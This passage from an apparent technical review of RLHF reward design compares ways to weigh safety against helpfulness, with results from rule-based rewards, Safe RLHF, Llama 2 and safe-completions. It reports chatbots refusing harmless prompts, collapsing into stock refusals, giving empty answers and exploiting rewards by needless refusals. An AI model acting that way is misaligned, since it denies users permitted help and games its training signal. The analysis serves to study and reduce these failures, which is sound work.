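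The Bradley-Terry loss, in contrast, never reaches zero and keeps falling as the gap between scores widens. The hinge loss sets the size of the safety reward as well as its direction, making it large enough to correct the helpfulness model's mistakes without favoring anything larger. The researchers also added a small penalty on large weights. The result is still a compromise, because every prompt of the same type shares one set of weights. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type are enough.

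Developers can also test the combined reward before training a chatbot on it. Mu and colleagues set aside some of the synthetic replies and counted how often the reward ranked a flawed reply above the ideal one. The helpfulness reward alone did not separate perfect refusals from bad refusals or disallowed content. The table gives the error rates after they added the rules.

| Correct response | Errors with the smallest grader | Errors with the largest grader |
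|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Soft refusal | 23.2% | 0.5% |
| Full answer | 32.7% | 1.5% |

The smallest grader made most of its mistakes on prompts that the chatbot should answer. Chatbots trained with small graders were about as safe as the others but refused more harmless prompts, as these error rates suggest. Testing the first human-data reward model this way would probably have revealed its near tie too, before anyone used computing time on reinforcement learning.

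### How well the rules worked

In the main experiment, Mu and colleagues trained three chatbots of about GPT-4's size. Members of the research team then judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They counted 283 harmless prompts in the test and 70 that called for a hard refusal.

| Source of the safety reward | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless prompts not refused |
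|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human comparisons, corrected | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The chatbot trained with rules refused about a fifth as many harmless prompts as the one trained on human comparisons. For example, only the latter refused a question about the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

The safety column makes the helpfulness-only model look safer than it is, because it appears to include answers to harmless prompts. On a separate set of 790 unsafe prompts from real users, that model gave disallowed content about 31% of the time, compared with 4% for the rule-trained model and 0.2% for the human-data model. The rule-trained model was slightly less safe than the human-data model but made far fewer needless refusals.

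These last figures come from an automatic evaluation that uses the same propositions as the training reward. If the grader fails to detect some kind of harmful reply, training can encourage that reply and the evaluation won't detect it either. Mu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of shared errors, although they used different prompts for training and testing. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, and the human judges both ranked the three models in the same order as the automatic evaluation. Llama Guard 2 classified 14%, 5% and 1% of the models' answers as unsafe.

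The human-data model did much better on XSTest's harmless prompts, refusing only 4.5% of them. XSTest supplied at most 198 of the 283 harmless prompts in the human evaluation, so the model must have refused a far larger share of the others, perhaps 40%. Those came from real conversations that an automatic filter had flagged as unsafe. A good XSTest score may therefore be weak evidence of how a chatbot handles the harmless but sensitive requests that people actually make.

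Mu and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller models, trained with about 0.5% of the compute. Before reinforcement learning, the human-data and rule-based versions both answered about nine in ten harmless prompts. Reinforcement learning lowered the human-data version's rate to 75% and raised the rule-based version's to 94%. Almost all of the difference between them therefore arose during training on the rewards.

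Developers also tried setting the weights by hand for the smaller models. An ideal reply earned 1, an acceptable reply with flaws in style earned 1/3, an unacceptable or illogical reply earned −1/3, and a reply with disallowed content earned −1. A second run multiplied these values by ten.

| Safety reward (smaller models) | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless prompts not refused | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
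|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Human comparisons, corrected | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Rules, fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Rules, hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Rules, hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Human comparisons plus rules | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |

The paper's appendix seems to swap the labels of the first two columns for these rows. Its text describes the human-data model as the safest and the most prone to over-refusal, and the table here follows the text.

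Multiplying the rule reward by ten raised safety by 2.4 points and reduced by 2.6 points the share of harmless prompts the model answered. The two shares being compared each have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so that drop could be noise. The standard errors also come from late checkpoints of a single run, and results might vary more if the whole run were repeated. The larger reward had its clearest effect on style, teaching the model to refuse politely and briefly.

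Correcting the comparisons had a far larger effect on over-refusal than this tenfold change in scale. But the rules already ranked most answers correctly, so multiplying their weights by ten mainly strengthened correct preferences. Some of the remaining harm may come from mislabelled prompts. An automatic classifier decided which rules applied to each prompt, and human labels agreed with about 90% of its hard-refusal decisions. When it wrongly called for refusing a harmless prompt, the rules rewarded the refusal, and the heavier weights would have made it harder for the helpfulness reward to outweigh that mistake.

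The last row of the table matters most to a developer who already has an overcautious reward model. Adding the rule reward to the human-data reward raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 75% to 92% and lowered safety by about 3 points. The rules can reverse a wrong ranking because they score the refusal itself and have separate weights for harmless prompts.

Rules work best where people can state the desired behaviour exactly. It's easy to write a rule about whether a reply contains an apology, but much harder to write rules for a good essay or for honest advice about someone's business plan. Mu and colleagues suggest combining rules with human comparisons in such cases.

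### Prompts that look alike

A reward model also has to distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones that use similar words. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well reward models handle similar prompts in general. It paired prompts such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM, each with its own correct answer. Given one of the questions, a reward model should score its correct answer above the answer to the other. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA did so 53.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 83% for people. On ordinary test comparisons, the same models chose the answer that people preferred about 76% of the time. These comparisons seldom require close attention to the prompt, since both answers were written for it.

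In a second test, Shen and colleagues checked whether an answer scored higher with its own question than with the similar one. The reward models were right 49.4% of the time. The first test is better evidence of weakness, because the second compares scores across prompts, and each prompt's scores can have a different offset. For example, a refusal should rank above a helpful answer after a question about killing a person and below it after one about killing a Python process. A model could score the refusal 2 after both questions and still rank it correctly, if it scored the helpful answer 0 after the question about a person and 4 after the Python question.

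Shen and colleagues then trained a reward model on pairs of similar questions and used it to train a chatbot. Human raters preferred this chatbot's answers in 42% of cases, preferred those of a chatbot trained with the standard reward model in 31%, and were unsure about the rest. The answers became more useful but hardly more factual. The questions came from the Stack Exchange forums, so the experiment did not measure refusals. But it suggests that safety data could be improved by pairing each dangerous prompt with a harmless one in similar words and including a refusal among the replies to both.

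Errors in harmlessness scores also vary with the topic. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 reward models, some of them chatbots acting as judges, on more than 18,000 pairs of answers to prompts from real users. The leading models did fairly well on non-violent crime and specialised advice. On sexual topics, some were right more than 70% of the time and others did worse than chance. All were weak on privacy and intellectual property. A single weight on the safety reward cannot correct errors that differ so much between topics. However, GPT-4 supplied the labels and agreed with human annotators on only 78% of the harmlessness pairs they checked, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

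Across all 19 reward models on the RMB leaderboard, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness have a positive correlation of about 0.7, so models that are better at judging one tend to be better at judging the other. Among the ten best models, the correlation is −0.57. The researchers concluded from this that a reward model can hardly excel at both, a trade-off that was already widely suspected. But choosing the ten best may have created part of this negative correlation. A model that is mediocre at judging one quality can only get into the top ten by being very good at the other, which pushes the correlation down even if the two skills don't conflict. The positive correlation across all 19 models suggests that it may be possible to reduce over-refusal without making the safety judgements worse.

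### Scoring each word

An ordinary reward model scores a whole answer with one number. If raters preferred a refusal because it left out a dangerous instruction, the number doesn't show which words mattered, and the policy may learn that refusing is always the safe choice. Zhou, Ji and colleagues tried to give more detailed feedback using the same preference comparisons in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (2025).

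One method uses a reward model that rewrites answers. During training, the model learns to turn the losing answer in a comparison into the winning one, and to copy the winning answer unchanged. To score a new answer, the method compares it with the rewritten version token by token. Each token before the first difference gets +1. From there on, a token gets −1 if the reward model would have written something else at that point, and 0 if it would have written the same token. The policy can thus keep a good opening and change only the part that went wrong.

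The researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B on safety comparisons. They measured helpfulness with a reward model from an earlier project, Safe RLHF, and measured safety by having GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's. The results for Llama 2 were as follows.

| Reward used in training | Helpfulness score | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | −2.65 | 50% |
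| Ordinary reward, one score per answer | −12.23 | 60% |
| Rewriting model, token scores added up | −8.22 | 64% |
| Rewriting model, separate token scores | −4.03 | 81% |

Training on the ordinary reward made the model far less helpful and only a little safer. The spread of its helpfulness scores shrank to about a third of its earlier size, which fits the researchers' explanation that the model had resorted to stock refusals such as "sorry but I cannot assist with that". The rewriting model avoided most of the damage, but only when each token kept its own score. Gemma-2B showed the same pattern.

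The experiment gives no refusal rates, so the size of the reduction in refusals is unknown. The test was also unusually hard for the ordinary reward, which was learned only from safety comparisons and gave no credit for being helpful. Mixing in a helpfulness reward, as most developers do, would probably have prevented some of the collapse. Both models are also small by current standards.

When the researchers removed the positive scores and kept only the penalties, Gemma-2B gave an empty answer 68.5% of the time and Llama 2 did so 86% of the time. An empty answer scores 0, and without positive scores no answer can score higher. Adding a constant to the reward of every complete answer doesn't change how answers compare, but adding one to every token does, because longer answers receive more of it. A developer who scores individual tokens therefore has to check that an empty or very short answer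 doesn't score best.

### Separate checks for refusals

Two projects from 2026 check refusals separately instead of relying on a general reward model to judge them. *WildReward* (2026) builds its training labels from what users say after a chatbot's reply, so "Thanks, this solves it" marks a good answer. But a user who asks for malware and gets a refusal is unlikely to say thanks. If the reward model treated every disappointed user as a sign of a bad reply, it would learn to score justified refusals too low, and a chatbot trained on it would comply with more dangerous requests. WildReward therefore uses another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to check whether the chatbot refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. This separates justified refusals from unjustified ones before the labels reach the reward model. The check depends on how accurately gpt-oss-120b judges harm. If it were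 overcautious, it would count refusals of harmless requests as justified, and refusals would again get the wrong score.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses two scores for replies to harmless prompts. One comes from Skywork, a general reward model that favours helpful answers, and the other from GPT-5-mini, which judges whether the reply is a refusal. The paper also defines a five-point severity scale, which runs from a direct answer through partial and standard refusals to a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation. This scale can capture evasive half-answers that a yes-or-no test misses.

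The final reward is an equally weighted average of the two scores, but the score with the wider spread has more influence on it. Suppose the general model scores a polite refusal 4 points higher than a clumsy but correct answer, while the refusal judge gives the answer 1 and the refusal 0. The refusal's final reward is then 1.5 points higher, even though the refusal judge correctly scored it lower. Unless the two scores have a similar spread, the developer has to choose the weights as carefully as they choose the judges.

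## Weighing safety against helpfulness

Even if a developer's helpfulness and harm scores both usually rank answers correctly, combining them with the wrong weight can cause over-refusal or over-output. In the simplest combination, the weight w multiplies the estimated harm:

reward = helpfulness − w × estimated harm

### Two thresholds for one weight

Suppose a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness, a refusal scores 0.2, and refusing does no harm. One user makes a harmful request, and the estimated harm of answering it is 1. Another user asks a harmless question in similar words. The estimated harm of answering this question should be 0, but the harm model gives it 0.3.

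Answering the harmful request earns 1 − w, so refusing it earns more once w exceeds 0.8. Answering the lookalike earns 1 − 0.3w, so refusing it earns more only once w exceeds about 2.7. A weight between these two values favours the right response to both users, while a lower weight favours answering both and a higher one favours refusing both.

The table shows the refusal rates that the refusal formula gives for these rewards, assuming that β is 0.1 and that the reference model refuses each request 10% of the time.

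| Weight w | Reward for answering the harmful request | Reward for answering the lookalike | Harmful request refused | Lookalike refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 45% | under 0.1% |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.55 | 99% | 0.3% |
| 3 | −2 | 0.1 | almost 100% | 23% |
| 5 | −4 | −0.5 | almost 100% | 99% |

A weight of 1 is between the two thresholds, but the refusal then scores only 0.2 higher than the answer, and the trained model still answers the harmful request more than half the time. For the model to refuse the harmful request at least 99% of the time and the lookalike at most 1% of the time, w has to be between about 1.5 and 1.9. A smaller β would widen this range towards the two thresholds.

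Each threshold is the helpfulness lost by refusing (here 0.8) divided by the estimated harm of answering, so errors in the harm estimates can narrow the range of weights that work. If the harm model gave the lookalike 0.6 instead of 0.3, the upper threshold would fall to 1.3. If it also underrated the harmful request at 0.7, the lower threshold would rise to 1.1. If the two estimates were equal, no weight would work. A real training set has thousands of prompts and usually one weight for all of them, so a few badly misjudged prompts can be enough to leave no weight that works.

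If the lookalike's harm were correctly estimated at 0, there would be no upper threshold, and even a weight of 1,000 would not favour refusing it. In this example, a heavy safety weight causes over-refusal only by magnifying an error in the harm estimate. Many real requests, such as a question about how to pick a lock, carry some risk. For those, choosing w also means judging how much risk a useful answer is worth.

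### Fixed weights in practice

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared seven fixed weights on harmlessness in training the same chatbot, Alpaca-7B, a small model built on Meta's first LLaMA. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. They then trained the chatbot on the reward minus the cost, with the cost multiplied by 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100.

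GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with Alpaca's. The two lowest and three highest weights led models to over-optimise either safety or helpfulness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but still did worse than a weight that was adjusted automatically during training.

The pattern fits the two thresholds, although GPT-4 judged helpfulness and harmlessness in general and did not count refusals of harmless prompts. The specific weights don't carry over to other projects, because doubling every cost model score would halve the best weight. In the paper's formula for the fixed-weight reward, the highest weights also make the reward much larger relative to the KL penalty, which may have added to the damage.

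### A weight that adjusts itself

Dai and colleagues adjust the weight during training by setting a limit on average harm and letting training find the weight that keeps the chatbot within it. This weight is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, like the one that enforces the constraint on probabilities in the derivation of the refusal formula.

Because a limit needs harm scores with a meaningful zero, the crowdworkers also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. The cost model learned to give unsafe answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones. Training then repeats four steps:

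1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the two models score the answers.
2. The training program updates a moving average of the cost.
3. If that average is above the limit, the program raises λ. If it is below, the program lowers λ.
4. The policy trains on (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ).

The division in the last step keeps the overall scale steady. At λ = 1 the reward and the cost each count for half, and at λ = 4 the cost counts for 80%. The method also splits the KL penalty between the two scores so that its size stays the same whatever λ is. Raising λ therefore shifts the balance towards safety without weakening the KL penalty, whereas raising w would weaken it.

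After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful than Alpaca's. Each round added new comparisons, and the later rounds also added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so the adjusting weight accounts for only part of the improvement.

The method reacts late because its moving average includes answers from before the latest updates. If the policy stops giving harmful answers, the average can stay above the limit for a while. λ then keeps rising, and the policy may start refusing harmless requests that look harmful before λ comes down again. The paper's update rule also raises λ by a larger percentage when λ is already large. With the step size from the later rounds, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises λ by about 8% per update when λ is 1, but by about 49%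 when λ is 5.

The limit also applies to the average cost, not to the cost of each answer. Dai and colleagues first applied it to every answer, then relaxed it because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every answer will meet it. Since safe answers have negative costs, they can offset harmful ones. A weapon recipe with a cost of 6 and three harmless replies with costs of −2 each average 0, which satisfies a limit of 0.

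The worked example shows what an average limit permits. The table gives the most helpful behaviour that stays within the limit if the KL penalty is ignored.

| Training prompts | Limit on average estimated harm | Harmful requests answered | Lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half harmful, half lookalikes | 0.2 | 10% | 0% |
| Half harmful, half lookalikes | 0.1 | 0% | 33% |
| 20% harmful, 80% lookalikes | 0.2 | 0% | 17% |
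| 10% harmful, 90% ordinary prompts with no estimated harm | 0.2 | 100% | none in the data |

In the last row, the chatbot can answer every harmful request without exceeding the limit, so λ falls to zero. The developer no longer has to choose a weight, but the limit and the mix of training prompts determine how often the chatbot refuses. Dai and colleagues set the limit by hand, at 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

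In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to chatbots that also take images. They found that the plain update could make the model collapse, so they capped λ. During training, λ rose quickly to the cap and stayed there while unsafe answers became rarer. It then oscillated with the reward and the cost, and finally fell to zero. After that, the cost affects training only if its average exceeds the limit again.

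With a fixed multiplier, Ji and colleagues' results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish. When the multiplier λ adjusted during training, the trained model beat the starting model in about 70% of comparisons on both helpfulness and safety, whatever λ's initial value. The method gives up some safety for helpfulness, because training doesn't reward a policy for becoming safer once it meets the limit. On their own test set, a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on safety alone won 96% of safety comparisons against the starting model, while the version trained with a limit won 58% on safety and 77% on helpfulness.

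### Charging for needless refusals

A safety reward can also favour refusals without a separate harm estimate. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer or refuse questions about images. One of their rewards scored only the form of the answer and gave refusals a strong advantage. Another also compared the answer's keywords with a reference answer, which made refusing everything much less rewarding. A large language model then judged what share of each model's answers exploited the reward, for example by refusing needlessly or inventing visual details.

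| Reward | Model with 2 billion parameters | Model with 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Form only, favours refusing | 42.6% | 18.3% |
| Adds keywords from a reference answer | 25.5% | 11.9% |

The larger model exploited both rewards less but was still biased towards refusing. It gave worse answers after training on the form-only reward than before reinforcement learning in 55% of comparisons. Ambiguous prompts made the problem worse, raising the small model's rate under that reward from 42.6% to 48.1%. Yao and colleagues changed both what the reward measures and how large its scores are, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the lopsided scores. The rates also include failures other than refusal.

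Another way to counter such a bias is to subtract something for each needless refusal, which adds another weight to choose. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, did this with SAFE-PRO, a method that teaches chatbots to ask about ambiguous requests. In their example, a user photographs a bottle of bleach and a bottle of acidic toilet cleaner and asks the chatbot to follow the instructions on the labels. Using either product alone is fine, but mixing them releases chlorine gas. The chatbot should ask which the user intends before it gives any quantities. The reward is

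1.0 × safety + 0.2 × helpfulness − 0.3 × over-refusal + 0.05 × efficiency

Over-refusal is 1 if the model refuses a harmless prompt and 0 otherwise. Efficiency is higher when the model asks fewer questions.

In early experiments, Cai and colleagues weighted safety and over-refusal about equally, and the model oscillated between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. They report this in one sentence, without measurements or an explanation.

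A near tie between answering and refusing could produce such swings. Suppose the model can't classify a prompt, and let q be the chance that the prompt is harmful. Ignoring the smaller terms, answering loses the safety point with probability q, and refusing incurs the over-refusal penalty with probability 1 − q. With equal weights, refusing scores better on average when q is above 50%. If about half of the unclear training prompts are harmful, the two choices are almost tied, and the mix of prompts in each batch could push the model either way. With weights of 1.0 for safety and 0.3 for over-refusal, refusing scores better when q is above 23%. The model should then be steadier on these prompts, but also more cautious.

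Even this small penalty cut the share of harmless prompts the model refused in MOSSBench, an over-refusal test for models that take images, from 33.5% to 19.7%. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 24.6%. The penalty didn't make the model less safe. In dialogues where a simulated user had a harmful aim, 15.8% ended in an unsafe answer with the penalty, compared with 17.9% without it. Cai and colleagues tested only weights of 0 and 0.3 in this comparison, so it doesn't show how close 0.3 is to the point where the swings begin. Asking a question probably also helped, because it gives the model an alternative to guessing whether to refuse.

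### Switching between rewards

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained the model using separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each giving scores between 0 and 1. Meta used only one of the two scores for each answer, rather than a weighted sum. It used the safety score if someone had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out an unsafe answer, or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. Meta then converted the scores back to an unbounded scale and normalised them to balance the reward against the KL penalty.

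The switch removes the weight, but it also removes any reward for helpfulness on tagged prompts. If a careful answer scores 0.90 for safety and a flat refusal scores 0.95, the refusal earns the higher reward, however useful the answer is. A harmless prompt containing an alarming word could easily get a tag. This may have contributed to Llama 2's many refusals on XSTest, although Röttger and colleagues suspected the training data, and no experiment has isolated the switch's effect.

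On untagged prompts, the risk is that the model says too much. In Meta's safety tests, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. On an untagged prompt, the rest would be rewarded according to their helpfulness scores. Even an unsafe answer that the threshold catches can earn a higher reward than a refusal. For example, if a dangerous prompt has no tag, a recipe with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a blunt refusal with a safety score of 0.99 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets only 0.05. The switch treats safety and helpfulness scores as if they were on the same scale, but the training of the two models doesn't guarantee that they are.

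Two rewards from 2026 also depend on the type of prompt but give credit for answering. *Self-ReSET* (2026) gives 1 point for any safe response to a harmful prompt. A response to a harmless prompt earns the point only if it is safe and not a refusal. Everything else gets 0. This reward tolerates some labelling mistakes. If a harmless prompt is mislabelled as harmful, a helpful answer and a refusal both earn 1, so the reward favours neither. Refusing earns more only if the safety judge also mistakes the helpful answer for an unsafe one. However, an excellent answer earns no more than a barely adequate one.

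*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses hand-set reward scores. On a harmful prompt, a safe answer gets 1.5. On a sensitive prompt, safety is worth 0.5 and complying is worth 1.0. If the two scores add up, a safe and helpful answer to a sensitive prompt gets 1.5, an unsafe answer 1.0 and a refusal 0.5. Training would then reward an unsafe answer more than a refusal. This does little damage if dangerous requests are rarely labeled "sensitive", so it is very important to label them correctly.

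All these rewards score the final answer. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* argues that even detailed scores of this kind are not enough to teach one model both goals. Its method also rewards the model for thinking through risky readings of a prompt in its written reasoning and for returning to a safe answer at the end. The paper reports less over-refusal than with standard safety training, in a model of only 1.5 billion parameters.

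### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Before changing its approach in August 2025, OpenAI had trained its reasoning model o3 to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this could fail. One request was for the current, battery, wire length and circuit resistance needed to ignite a firework compound from 25 metres away. o3 answered in full when the request was worded as an engineering problem, but refused to give the same information when the prompt began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

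The new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. Before reinforcement learning, the model studies examples of three kinds of response. It can answer directly, give general information without dangerous detail (a safe-completion), or decline while explaining why and suggesting alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one grader gives the answer a safety score s between 0 and 1, with 0 for severe or clear violations of the content policy and values in between for borderline ones. Another gives it a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1. An answer can earn helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or indirectly through a clear refusal with useful alternatives. The reward is

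r = h × s

In the worked example, let safety be 1 minus the estimated harm. Answering the harmful request then scores 1 × 0 = 0, and refusing scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Answering the lookalike scores 1 × 0.7 = 0.7, while refusing again scores 0.2. Multiplying helpfulness by safety gives the better response the higher score in both cases, without a weight.

Subtraction with w = 1 gives the same rewards here, because h × (1 − harm) equals h − h × harm, and h is 1 for a full answer. Multiplication in effect sets the weight on harm equal to the answer's helpfulness, so it still works after a change of scale that would make a fixed weight too small. Suppose the helpfulness grader gave scores ten times larger, 10 for a full answer and 2 for a refusal. With subtraction, w would then have to exceed 8, instead of 0.8, for refusing the harmful request to earn more than answering it. Answering it would still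 earn 0 under multiplication.

Unlike subtraction, multiplication depends on the zero point of the helpfulness scores. Adding 2 to both original scores makes them 3 and 2.2, which doesn't change the thresholds under subtraction. Under multiplication, answering the lookalike now earns 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 and refusing earns 2.2, so the chatbot learns to refuse it. Ordinary reward models have no fixed zero point, so a developer can't multiply their scores as they are. The graders have to use a scale where 0 means useless or clearly unsafe.

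The refusal's helpfulness score also now sets much of the balance between safety and helpfulness that w used to set. If that score is 0.2, the full answer earns more reward than the refusal whenever the answer's safety score is above 0.2. If the grader gave a harmful answer a safety score of 0.25, the chatbot would learn to give that answer. A developer could prevent this by giving refusals with good alternatives a higher helpfulness score, say 0.6. But a harmless answer with a mistaken safety score of 0.55 would then lose to a polite refusal. As with a weight, changing this score reduces one failure and increases the other.

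Multiplying helpfulness (h) by safety (s) helps more when a request has a useful middle course. Suppose a fully detailed answer has h = 1 and s = 0.4, and a general overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The overview scores 0.6, the detailed answer 0.4 and a refusal 0.2. Subtracting the harm at w = 1 would rank the three in the same order, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from offering the overview and scoring it properly.

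*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) lets developers combine rewards by taking their minimum, or a smooth approximation of it. Taking the smaller of h and s for each answer would give the same verdicts as the product in the worked example. But Takakura and colleagues average each reward across answers before taking the minimum, so the safety average could stay high despite a few dangerous answers, as it can under a Lagrange multiplier. They also warn that when two rewards favour opposite ends of a scale, an equally weighted sum can favour an answer halfway between them every time. For a chatbot, that could mean giving vague half-answers to both dangerous and harmless requests. They have not tested their method on refusals.

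### Safe-completions compared with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with the old refusal method and one with safe-completions, and kept the rest of the training the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Outside reviewers judged the answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, sampled from ChatGPT traffic, without knowing which model had written them.

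| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completions) | 90% | 56% |

Safe-completion training made the model more helpful, and the reviewers rated its answers at least as safe. In the controlled pair, the model trained this way gave answers in the lowest safety category a third less often. GPT-5 Thinking gave them half as often as o3, but it is also newer and more capable, so only the controlled pair shows what the training method contributed.

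An automatic grader checked answers to about 9,000 prompts on a wider range of topics. In the controlled pair, safety improved on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It stayed about the same on harmless and malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 15% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 43% of o3's.

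Even the controlled comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying rather than adding, because the two versions also differed in their example answers and in whether they earned credit for indirect help. A weighted sum with the same examples and the same credit might have done as well.

The gain in helpfulness is also weaker evidence of a drop in over-refusal than it seems. The largest increase in the controlled pair, more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4, was on malicious prompts. The automatic grader gave flat refusals 1 by definition, safety advice 2 and concrete alternatives 3, so a model that declines more helpfully gains a point or two without answering any more requests. On harmless prompts, where over-refusal occurs, the gain was small. Some users with legitimate aims may even get less help than before. A professional planning a display could have asked the engineering version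 of the firework question, but GPT-5 gave no figures in reply and suggested consulting the safety standards and the manufacturer's data instead.

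## Why training swings or collapses

A chatbot learns from its combined safety and helpfulness rewards through thousands of small updates. Each update first converts the rewards into advantages, and this calculation can change how much each reward counts, even if the developer chose the combination well and never changes the reward weights. The chatbot's behaviour may then swing between checkpoints (saved copies of the model), as when Cai and colleagues' model alternated between refusing too much and complying too much. It may also collapse into one kind of answer.

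### Step size in PPO

In the basic update, the step (the change to the model's parameters) is proportional to the advantages, so multiplying every advantage by ten makes the step ten times as long. Suppose refusals score well on one batch of sensitive prompts. A short step raises the refusal rate slightly, and later batches can correct the increase. A long step might raise the rate from 10% to 60%, including on harmless prompts outside the batch, and the next batch might then make it too low.

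PPO's clipping only partly prevents large policy changes. At the first step on each batch, the policy has not yet changed, so every probability ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. A large first step can take a ratio well past the limit of 1.2. The clip then removes the gradient that would push the ratio further, but it does not bring the ratio back.

Most developers use an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If all the rewards had been ten times larger from the start, Adam would cancel most of the difference. It doesn't cancel a sudden jump in scale, because the running average takes time to catch up. Adam also doesn't change the relative influence of prompts within a batch, so a prompt whose answers' rewards differ by 4 points still has about ten times the influence of one whose answers' rewards differ by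 0.4.

Large rewards also add noise through the value function, PPO's estimate of the expected reward. If it predicts 1 and the answers score around 10, every advantage is about +9, so training reinforces good and bad answers alike. These errors cancel on average, because the average update is the same whatever expected reward is subtracted from the actual one. But each batch contains a limited sample of answers, so its update depends heavily on which answers it includes.

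Developers often whiten the rewards, which means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, as Meta did for Llama 2. Many also clip them, for example to within five standard deviations of the mean. Suppose 99 answers have rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a scoring error gives one more answer a reward of 50. Whitening turns the 50 into about 9.8, and clipping lowers it to 5. However, the outlier has already raised the standard deviation to about 5, so whitening shrinks a one-point difference between two ordinary answers to 0.2, and clipping afterwards does not restore it.

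If whitening doesn't include the KL penalty, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation also changes their size relative to β. If a refusal's reward is 0.5 higher than the alternative's, the gap becomes 2 after division by a standard deviation of 0.25, but only 0.25 after division by 2. At a β of 0.1, the refusal formula turns a 10% refusal rate into almost 100% in the first case and 58% in the second. The standard deviation can also fall during training as the policy's answers become more alike, so dividing by it enlarges the remaining reward differences more. Whitening doesn't prevent over-optimisation either, since Fu and colleagues' model collapsed even with standardised rewards.

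By 2023, PPO had a reputation for failed runs. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) wrote that PPO is hard to train and scale up because it must coordinate four models at once (the policy, the reward model, the value function and the reference model). They attributed its sensitivity to settings to sparse rewards (usually one score for a whole answer) and inefficient exploration of the many possible wordings. After comparing many implementations, they concluded that limits on how far the policy can move matter most for stability. Their combination of settings, PPO-max, allowed longer training of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They also found that the reward and the training loss were poor indicators of instability, while answer length, KL divergence from the starting model and perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about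 each next word) were more informative.

### What GRPO cancels

GRPO's normalisation cancels the overall scale of the rewards for each prompt. This removes one way to choose a bad scale, but it also discards the size of the differences between rewards. Suppose two refusals each score 1.01 and two helpful answers each score 1.00. The advantages are +1 for the refusals and −1 for the answers, the same as if the refusals had scored 5 and the answers 0.

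GRPO usually applies the KL penalty outside the advantage, so β no longer keeps the effect of a tiny lead small. Suppose every refusal scores 1.01 and every helpful answer scores 1.00. By the refusal formula, this lead of 0.01 would raise the refusal rate from 10% to about 11% at a β of 0.1. With GRPO's normalisation, the same lead pushes towards refusing as hard as a lead of 5 would. If the scores stayed the same, the KL penalty would stop the push only when almost every answer was a refusal.

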